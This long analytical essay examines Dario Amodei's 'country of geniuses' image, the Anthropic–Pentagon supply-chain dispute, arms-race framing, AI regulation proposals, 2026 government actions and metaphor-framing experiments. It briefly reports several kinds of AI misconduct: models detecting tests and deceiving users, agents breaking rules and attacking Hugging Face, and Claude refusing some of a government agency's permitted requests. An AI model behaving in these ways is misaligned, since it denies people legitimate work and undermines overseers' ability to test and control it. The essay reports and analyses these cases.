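When Trump and Hegseth announced these measures, their complaint was about who commands the military, and neither compared Anthropic with a country. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote that the decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. Michael's phrase "hostile party" is closer to the language of rival states, but he meant a supplier that might tamper with its product. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he repeated that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

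The government put *The Adolescence of Technology* into the official record of its decision, where it takes up 88 pages. But the passages Judge Lin quotes from it are about limits on AI abuses within democracies. It was commentators who went from describing Anthropic as an awkward supplier to describing it as a rival power.

The best-known of them is Ben Thompson, who wrote *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026) in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. Techmeme's *Anthropic's concerns are legitimate, but its position is intolerable* summarizes his view. He argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, and comparable to nuclear weapons, the American government can't tolerate a private company holding it independently. He adds that America's enemies are developing their own autonomous weapons.

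This argument works only if AI gives its holder power on the scale of a nation's, no government can share final authority over that much power with someone on its own territory, and a company that reserves a right to refuse is claiming a share of that authority. The government would then have to bring the company under its command or break it, however good the company's reasons were.

Amodei himself made the claim about power when he warned of a possible takeover and compared selling chips to selling nuclear weapons. He even listed AI companies among the dangerous owners such a country might have. Thompson is in effect holding him to his own description. Aschenbrenner had reached much the same view of private command in 2024. By April 2026, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, had all publicly discussed possible nationalisation.

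Others drew a comparison to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), Torenberg, of the venture capital firm a16z, retells a scene from the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*. Oppenheimer tells President Truman that he has blood on his hands, and Truman replies that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. The Atlantic made the same comparison in *Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment*. Amodei partly invites it, since he has recommended *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history of the Manhattan Project.

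But Oppenheimer worked for the government, which had paid for the bomb and owned it. Anthropic owns Claude and licenses it to customers, so the comparison assumes the government's command of Claude, which the two sides were disputing. A bomb's builder also has no influence over what it does once it is dropped, whereas Anthropic's training affects every answer Claude gives.

### Where the argument needs a real country

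Taking the image literally makes sense of Hegseth's two threats, one of which treats Anthropic as a danger while the other treats Claude as essential. A private army could be both dangerous and indispensable, and a government might sensibly want either to command it or to get rid of it. Amodei called this combination of threats "inherently contradictory", and Judge Lin took the inconsistency as a sign that the government didn't really fear sabotage. They are right about an ordinary supplier.

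The image doesn't fit what the government did. The label removed Claude from the Pentagon but left Anthropic with all its chips and models. A government that believed a datacenter in Indiana held a hostile nation would hardly just stop buying from it. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its most capable model at hacking, and the National Security Agency was starting to use it, according to news reports.

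Accepting "all lawful uses" wouldn't have solved the problem of a rival power either, because a company as strong as a nation could break its promises. The government told Judge Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. She took this as a concession that signing wouldn't have spared the company.

OpenAI poses another problem for Thompson's argument. By Epoch AI's count, it was using nearly 50% more computing power than Anthropic at the end of 2025, so its "country of geniuses" would be larger. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Thompson could answer that a government can tolerate a powerful company that accepts its authority, and that OpenAI had reached an agreement. But that answer works only while the government can enforce the agreement, which requires the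 company to be much weaker than a nation.

Thompson's argument is more convincing as one about timing. A government that waits until a company is as strong as a nation may no longer be able to make the company obey, so it should settle who is in command early. This argument holds even if the country of geniuses doesn't exist yet, as long as it may well arrive. But it is a reason for laws that apply to every frontier lab, and it gives little support to a label for one of them.

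M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, thinks it is time to drop the nuclear comparison. The facts about Claude in early 2026 support him. A model on the Pentagon's systems doesn't change until someone replaces it, and Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or see what people ask it. Anthropic couldn't enforce its two prohibitions, which existed only in the contract. The Pentagon commanded the instances already running on its systems. Unlike a neighbouring country, they could also be replaced with a competitor's in about seven months, which limited what Anthropic could demand.

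Amodei's refusal over weapons also depends on present models not being geniuses, since he said they were too unreliable to choose targets alone. A population of models more capable than any general would presumably not have that problem. His objection to surveillance, however, gets stronger as the models improve.

### The case against a difficult supplier

The government's better argument, which doesn't need the image, is that the Pentagon would depend on Anthropic for each new model even if Anthropic couldn't interfere with the old one. Katsas pointed out at the May hearing that AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today". Joel Thayer (2026) makes a similar case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Judge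 Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it. This is only partly reassuring, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and can learn to deceive the people who use them. The tests might well miss something a supplier had deliberately hidden in a model.

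A supplier can also cause trouble without meaning to. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the commercial version, which has stricter safeguards, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests malice, but a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

These are good reasons to test models carefully and to have more than one supplier, but weaker reasons to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining issue was whether to trust Anthropic, and a company that states its objections openly gives its customer less reason to suspect hidden ones than a company that keeps its objections to itself.

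### Refusal as a check on the state

The strongest reply to Thompson builds on Amodei's January warning that AI would free rulers from depending on people who can refuse orders. If AI does the work of analysts and soldiers, the company that makes it is one of the few parties left that could refuse. This argument also relies fairly heavily on the image of a country of geniuses, because the more of the state's work the geniuses could do, the more it would matter that someone could refuse.

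One company's refusal doesn't stop much by itself. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If each of four suppliers had a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. But Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demand public and brought the matter before judges. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers. So did Dwarkesh Patel and ChinaTalk, who had both questioned Amodei about his "country of geniuses".

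Thompson's side can fairly ask who would check the company. Voters didn't choose Amodei, and a supplier that can refuse to help with surveillance can also refuse to help with something voters want. The risk is smaller when the company can only decline to sell, because the government can then buy from another supplier. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, which a rival power would be unlikely to do. If one company had the only country of geniuses, its refusal would in effect decide for everyone, and Thompson's worry would be much harder to answer.

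Until then, contracts and ordinary law may be enough to restrain both sides. The Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and a company can turn down a contract. The law also restrained Hegseth, and the government's lawyers conceded that he had no legal basis for barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. They also told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

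The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens this reply. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic is a party to the case, and the majority held that Hegseth had acted within the law and the Constitution. But if Anthropic is right about what the ruling allows, the government can treat a company like a rival power without showing that it is one.

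## The country as a national asset, and what governments did (June to December 2026)

Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply chain label in court. In January he had asked a national security adviser to assess the country of geniuses as a danger. In the June essay, he considers what a nation could do with its own country of geniuses.

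He assigns 10 million geniuses each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, and covers the other 50 million with "and so on". Four of the five groups do military or intelligence work, whereas in October 2024 he described biologists in the most detail.

He writes that a nation with this workforce could have the same advantage over one without it that World War II Marines would have over medieval swordsmen. He thinks the same might be true if the weaker nation had AI but was three years behind. This is an exaggeration even by his own figures. He forecasts a century of progress in biology in a decade, and at that rate a three-year lead would equal 30 years of progress, while the Marines and the swordsmen are some 500 years apart. An army of 1915, 30 years before the Marines of 1945, already had machine guns, heavy artillery and aircraft. It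 would still have lost badly to them, so a weaker version of the claim holds. But three years is longer than the lead Anthropic hopes to get from tighter chip controls, which is 12 to 24 months by 2028.

### The coalition and the safety test

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other with AI-built drones, cyberdefences and shared intelligence, and align their safety rules. They would also coordinate drug approvals, so that AI-designed medicines reach patients sooner, and help one another through unemployment crises. Amodei wants the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out to grow steadily until, ideally, every country belongs.

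This adds conditions for entry to the entente strategy of 2024. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons at home and have courts and senior officers oversee those used abroad, perhaps through an "off switch". He would stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

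These were proposals because the United States didn't yet have such rules, so the coalition's most powerful member would not have met the conditions for joining. Amodei doesn't say who would judge whether a country meets them. He promises that each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, which would make the conditions hard to enforce against the United States, because the other members depend on it for chips.

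Washington already had its own supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica. According to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), officials describe it as uniting the nations that are home to the most advanced technology companies. Its stated aims include reliable supply chains, minerals, energy and new markets, but none concerns how members treat their own citizens.

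At home, Amodei wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Before this proposal, Anthropic had mostly supported disclosure laws, arguing that nobody knew which dangers would appear or how to test for them. He now thinks Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model of April 2026, has settled the matter. Qualified outside testers would check any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release only on those grounds, and there would be protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private firms that the government licenses and inspects.

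This is much stronger than disclosure, and it puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. The comparison with aircraft is weaker when the danger is loss of control. Unlike an airliner, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it can do harm before it is released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a test before release would have come too late.

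Alex Amadori had made a similar objection in June, in a LessWrong post replying to the essay. He argued that restricting the deployment of powerful AI isn't enough, and that governments need to restrict its development worldwide. A law could count a company's own use of a model as deployment, but Amodei doesn't propose this.

### An aircraft, nuclear material and a country

Amodei uses three comparisons for AI, and each recommends a different policy.

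| AI is like | The danger | What a government should do |
|---|---|---|
| An aircraft | A faulty product kills people | Test each model, then let the company sell it |
| Weaponizable nuclear material | Whoever obtains it may threaten humanity | Restrict who can have it |
| A country | A rival's population outmatches one's own | Build a larger one with allies and keep chips from rivals |

The aircraft comparison is about regulation today. The nuclear comparison is about a later stage, "perhaps relatively soon", when testing would no longer be enough. But he also uses nuclear weapons to convey how much AI will change relations between states. The "country of geniuses" appears in the chapter on geopolitics.

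Governments regulate airliners and bombers differently, even when the same firm builds both, but a single AI model can do both civilian and military work. If it were as capable as Amodei expects, the model that answers a shop's customers could also supply the 10 million weapons researchers, and passing a safety test wouldn't make it any less useful to an enemy who rented it. A government that thought of chips as nuclear material also wouldn't share them "freely" with its allies.

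He also asks for more evidence before regulating AI than before denying chips to adversaries. On regulation, he says "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves", and wants rules for the dangers that are emerging now. On geopolitics, he wants to deny chips to adversaries because of a country of geniuses that is still a year or two away. The best defence of this difference is that chip factories and alliances take years to build, so governments have to decide about them early. But he begins the essay by complaining that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to the country of geniuses. If that is right, work on the stricter rules has to start early too.

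### Can talk of a race start one?

Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls when he reviewed the January essay, but didn't think "an aggressively adversarial framing" would lead to good outcomes. The June essay, with its Marines and swordsmen, is more adversarial than the January one.

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and his co-author Cave warned that talk of a race could be dangerous because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in a later book chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

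A simple model shows how belief in such a story could make it true. Suppose two states each decide whether to race. If neither races, each gets a payoff of a. If only one races, it gets b and the other gets d. If both race, each gets c. A state that thinks the other will race with probability q does better by racing if q(c − d) > (1 − q)(a − b). If a is 10, b is 8, c is 2 and d is −6, each state does best when neither races, but either will race if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to do so. Talk of a race raises q. The comparison with swordsmen also lowers d, because it makes falling behind look worse. If d falls to −16, either state will race if it thinks the other is more than 10% likely to do so.

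Amodei doubts that rivals would stop, and his reason amounts to saying that b is larger than a. He thinks AI is worth so much, economically and militarily, that an autocracy would rather have it alone than have everyone give it up, and that nobody could enforce an agreement. In that case a state does better by racing whatever it believes about the other, and softer language would not change that.

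Much therefore depends on what China's leaders want. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gathers evidence that they aren't trying to build superintelligence. China's main AI plan doesn't mention it and focuses on getting existing AI into factories and services. The government hasn't pooled the country's computing power for one big project. Its economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity.

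This is good evidence that Beijing hasn't been racing towards superintelligence, but weaker evidence that it would agree to stop. A government that thinks of AI as a utility like electricity won't want to give it up. It might accept a limit on only the largest training runs, since most of the uses it cares about don't need them.

Amodei claims that others would build powerful AI anyway, and the evidence also bears on who those others are. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh says American companies are the ones racing, and Amodei has said that one law can bind all of them. He could answer that Chinese companies are only months behind and would catch up during a long pause whether or not their government was racing. That is a reason to keep a pause short, or to negotiate with China before starting one, but it doesn't rule out a pause.

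Others have used the race mostly to argue against regulation. When California considered requiring safety tests in 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

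Amodei wants the testing that these companies fought, so it would be unfair to accuse him of using China to avoid regulation. But he can't control who repeats his picture. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the idea of an arms race leads governments to put off rules at home and negotiate half-heartedly abroad, while everyone claims to support "responsible AI". Anthropic has also used the language of a race. After Amodei met White House officials in April 2026, it listed "America's lead in the AI race" among the priorities it shared with the government, Global News reported.

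Some direct evidence shows harm in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was attending a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one person's account, but it matches the mechanism in the model quite precisely.

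The most uncomfortable objection for Amodei is that his image could make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have often attacked a rival before it could gain a decisive advantage. They think such an attack over AI is less likely partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The same complacency leads policymakers to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Amodei is trying to end that complacency with an image that presents the danger as another nation's strength. If he convinces Beijing as well as Washington, each will worry more about AI but also have more reason to strike. Amadori complains that the June essay doesn't deal with the risk of war. The essay does propose a mutual defence plan, but it doesn't consider what an excluded nuclear power might do while the coalition pulls ahead.

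### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption behind both the nuclear comparison and the country of geniuses. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and people to stay in control of it. They regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative. They recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean any policy that limits how many people can get powerful AI, including chip controls, licences and bans on freely downloadable models.

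They argue that nonproliferation can't last, because the know-how is already widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so governments would have to watch more and more people to enforce it. They also argue that it is brittle, because if everyone relies on a few approved models, one flaw exposes them all, as when worms spread through computers that all ran Windows. And if someone steals a restricted model, a society that relied on the restriction has few other defences. Resilience means measures such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better AI tools for people who defend computer networks.

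Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that openly released models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, as they believe, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain if they are wrong. Central control would have the opposite effects. They don't think policymakers can find a compromise between the two, so they suggest starting with the measures that help in either case.

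In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan applied this to the argument over Mythos. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't the ones doing the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Amodei's safety test would do the first two, since it blocks a company's product because a criminal might misuse it, but it wouldn't bypass ordinary lawmaking if Congress passed it. They consider chip controls a modest measure, and think voluntary tests before release could help by giving defenders time. So they are closer to Amodei on policy than their view of AI suggests.

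Kapoor and Narayanan disagree more with Amodei about the nuclear comparison. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, and they see no equivalent for AI. Amodei would say the equivalent is chips. They argue that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions can delay access to similar capabilities by only months.

Those months may still help, depending on how people use them. If defenders fix half of the remaining software flaws every h months, and attackers get a dangerous model t months after defenders do, the share of flaws still open when attackers get it is 2^(−t/h). With a six-month head start, that share is 25% if h is three months but about 71% if h is a year. Large software companies may well manage the faster rate, but hospitals and small towns probably won't, and a delay does little good for them unless someone also pays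 for the repairs.

The events of July weaken one part of the case for normal technology, the claim that ordinary commercial caution will catch dangerous systems early. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that an AI system that broke rules to finish its task would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". But OpenAI restarted its experiments soon after its agents had caused an outage, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. The incident doesn't weaken the argument for resilience, because a better-defended network would have helped no matter who the attacker was.

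### Mythos and the summer's orders

Amodei had predicted that a competent adviser would call the country of geniuses perhaps the most serious threat in a century. The events of 2026 show how officials behave when AI alarms them, but not whether governments would agree with that adviser, because no AI system equivalent to 50 million geniuses existed that year.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model alarmed governments in April. Anthropic withheld it from the public but, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. There were 20 of these organisations at first and 150 later, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of the big banks to discuss the model. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said Anthropic had agreed to hold it back until officials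 "have figured everything out", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*. Canada's central bank also met with the country's banks about Mythos, and the Bank of England planned to do the same with British banks. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and called it a "step up", Fortune (2026) reported.

These governments treated Mythos as a hazardous product. Financial regulators were the officials most visibly in charge, and they asked what it could do to the systems they supervise. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies also wanted to use the model. Later that month, the White House was consulting companies on how to deploy Mythos and drafting an order that might also ease its quarrel with Anthropic. A source in Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring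 back Anthropic* (2026) called the effort a way to "save face". On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly released a version with added safeguards.

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI a week earlier, on 2 June. Under it, the government reviews frontier models through a voluntary framework, which it kept confidential. In September a group of organisations asked the president to publish the framework, objecting to a secret process that gives the government priority access to new models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Like Amodei's proposal, the review has someone examine models for danger. But the framework is voluntary and confidential, whereas aviation rules are binding and public, and secrecy is more usual for weapons.

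A directive on national security, also from June, treats AI as a weapon. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks, and says this places AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters". In February the same administration had presented AI as a trade good. Its delegation to a summit in India offered American AI to allies and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China also fits that view. Amodei criticizes this view in June, complaining that people regard AI as an instrument of trade policy.

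### The accord and the NSA's request

On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). An executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence" without changing its legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

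Governments treat hazardous products and banks this way. The accord includes outside auditors, which Amodei had asked for, but it is voluntary, and he wanted the government to be able to block a model. A state that believed it faced a hostile nation would be unlikely to ask that nation's owners to hire an auditor.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, made a request closer to what Amodei's adviser might recommend. In early December, Digg summarised a New York Times report that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

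The agency was treating knowledge as a weapon. Knowledge is harder to control than a model or a chip, because someone who understands a mathematical weakness can explain it in a conversation. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so slowing the research would be a mistake, though she wants careful disclosure. Her argument is strong if rivals are likely to find the same weaknesses soon, but weaker if the American models are far enough ahead to give defenders time to replace the broken codes.

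In May, Kapoor and Narayanan had cited past restrictions on cryptography as a warning. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent fits only partly, because the government was trying to keep people from getting strong encryption in the 1990s, while the NSA was now asking companies to stop looking for ways to break it.

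### China's list and the talks

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not letting foreigners use it through a website or app. It would also exempt technology that developers have already published. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

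Under these rules, foreigners could pay to use China's AI models, but the models would have to stay in China. China would be treating AI as a valuable trade good with some dangerous uses. This is consistent with the evidence that its planners see AI as something like the steam engine, since Britain once banned the export of textile machinery. The same month, Rendall and colleagues doubted that a real race was under way, partly because they didn't yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's list and the NSA's request are small steps in that direction.

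In May, according to Transformer, the United States and China were also considering official discussions on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. This adversarial language evidently didn't prevent talks. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that in September Washington announced a regular dialogue with Beijing and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

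The talks have produced little in writing. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent described an agreement on AI as a weapon, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this.

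China said in its own account, which Thorbecke (2026) cites in *The AI arms race has a new front*, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Of the official statements from 2026 described here, this is the closest to Amodei's first worry, that the geniuses might have aims of their own. It treats that as a danger to both countries, whereas Amodei's coalition would exclude China. None of these accounts mentions a proposal to limit the largest training runs, so the talks haven't tested his belief that rivals would refuse such a limit.

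## How the image was received, and what experiments on framing show

*The Adolescence of Technology* is nearly 20,000 words long, so many people probably learned about it from news stories. Five stories from its first days emphasized quite different points, and only one included Amodei's request to think like a national security adviser.

### What the press kept

Axios, which had the essay before publication, quoted the passage about 50 million people under the heading "AI with nation-state power". It kept the words Amodei expects in the official report, "single most serious national security threat", but cut the sentences in which he asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser. Without them, the phrase reads more like a finding than the outcome of a thought experiment.

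Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) Fortune article, *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, kept Amodei's rejection of doomerism and his condition that the country could take over the world "if for some reason it chose to do so". The headline was less accurate, attributing the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners to *every* AI cluster, whereas Amodei had asked readers to suppose one such country. The story's reference to a threat from a century ago misreads "in a century", which means only that nothing in the past hundred years was worse.

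Gizmodo quoted the question to the adviser almost in full, then pointed out that Anthropic is building the country in the analogy, which it thought undermined the warning. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief*, a reprint from the Financial Times, mentions neither the country nor the adviser. But it defines powerful AI as "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist", a phrase from Amodei's description of the 50 million imaginary people.

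In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, also in Fortune, Kahn (2026) found the essay's remedies more newsworthy than its warnings. He described the co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth and the case for taxing AI profits, and called the essay partly a "marketing message". He did not mention the "country of geniuses", and wrote that most headlines were about Amodei's forecast of white-collar job losses.

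| Story | Country | Adviser's question | "Most serious threat" | Caveats | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Yes | No | Yes | Amodei is optimistic, on conditions | Candour, philanthropy |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | Yes | No | Yes | The country would have to choose to attack | Claude's constitution, disclosure laws |
| Gizmodo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Progress may not continue | None |
| The Irish Times | No | No | No | The risks arise if AI develops unchecked | None |
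| Kahn | No | No | No | Amodei's past forecasts were partly wrong | Philanthropy, taxes, new roles for staff |

The five articles almost entirely left out the cures and economic growth from the 2024 essay. Axios and Quiroz-Gutierrez each mentioned that essay in passing, but none of the articles described what the geniuses might do for medicine. The articles show that some journalists picked up the image, but they can't show that the image changed any reader's mind.

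### Congress already had a race

The phrase has spread among people who write about AI policy. It is hard to find an American legislator or official who has used it in public, though members of Congress talk about AI so much that one of them may well have.

Members of Congress treated AI as a security matter without relying on the "country of geniuses" image. At a House Select Committee (2025) hearing seven months before Amodei's essay, the chairman, John Moolenaar, called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and asked whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that Senator Ted Cruz wanted to "outrace" China instead of imposing European-style rules. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in June 2026 about advanced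 chips reaching China.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, came closer to Amodei's first worry, though even he took the race as his starting point. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, quotes him asking whether, in this race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". If Congress used more security language after January 2026, the essay is only one of several possible causes, and the alarm over Mythos is probably a better explanation.

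Lawyers have dealt with analogies that change policy for longer. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas surveys 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy affected how governments regulated the internet. According to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), the review dates from 2023 and sorts the analogies into five categories by the aspect of AI they emphasise. Maas's examples in The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* include AI as an "agent" and as a "critical strategic asset". The country of geniuses can be both, which helps explain how Amodei could use it to describe a threat in January and a national advantage in June.

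Historical cases are weak evidence that an analogy shapes policy, because a government that already wants to regulate something strictly may pick an analogy that supports doing so. Finding out whether the wording itself makes a difference requires an experiment that assigns it at random.

### Beasts and viruses

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half the students read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When asked to write down what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group and 56% of the virus group favoured enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, over social reform, such as better schools.

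Only 3% of people said the metaphor was the part of the paragraph that influenced them most, while the vast majority chose the statistics. The effect persisted in a test of 253 people where the two versions differed by a single word. Enforcement was favoured by 71% of those who read "beast" and 54% of those who read "virus".

The position of the metaphor seemed to matter. In another version of the experiment, people chose which aspect of the city to investigate. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose the police or the prisons. When it came in the last sentence, the figures were 31% and 36%, a difference small enough to be chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what they read next. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported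 that the metaphor's effect persisted when people chose from a list of ready-made policies.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tested that list of policies again and found no effect from the metaphors. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might support either metaphor. Their first three experiments had about 250 participants each, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but probably not a small one, so they ran a fourth with 1,026. They scored each person's top two policies from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The average scores were 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version.

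Two of the experiments also measured opinions beforehand. Reading about crime made people more favourable to enforcement whichever version they read, and the metaphor had no clear effect. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), where they blamed one item on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes. In 2011, people had rated these as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform (59 on a scale of 100). By 2014 the rating had fallen to 37, but Steen and colleagues still counted the programmes as enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform, the beast group in the fourth experiment was 4.9 percentage points more likely to choose enforcement. Their new experiment, with 526 people, found a difference of 5.1 points.

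The correction is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the data, and under the old coding the pooled results went in the opposite direction. Their last experiment is more useful because it dropped the disputed item and offered 521 people only police patrols or school reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. Thibodeau and Boroditsky call this significant because people's choices matched the metaphor they were given more than half the time. A direct comparison of the two groups is less conclusive. With about 260 people in each, the 7.6-point difference has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the true effect could be between slightly below zero and 16 points.

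Metaphors probably shift opinion on crime by about 5 to 8 points, rather than the original estimate of 18. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky emphasised that the effect was larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. But in the patrols experiment, the party gap was 22 points, almost three times the effect of the metaphor.

### Arms races and other AI messages

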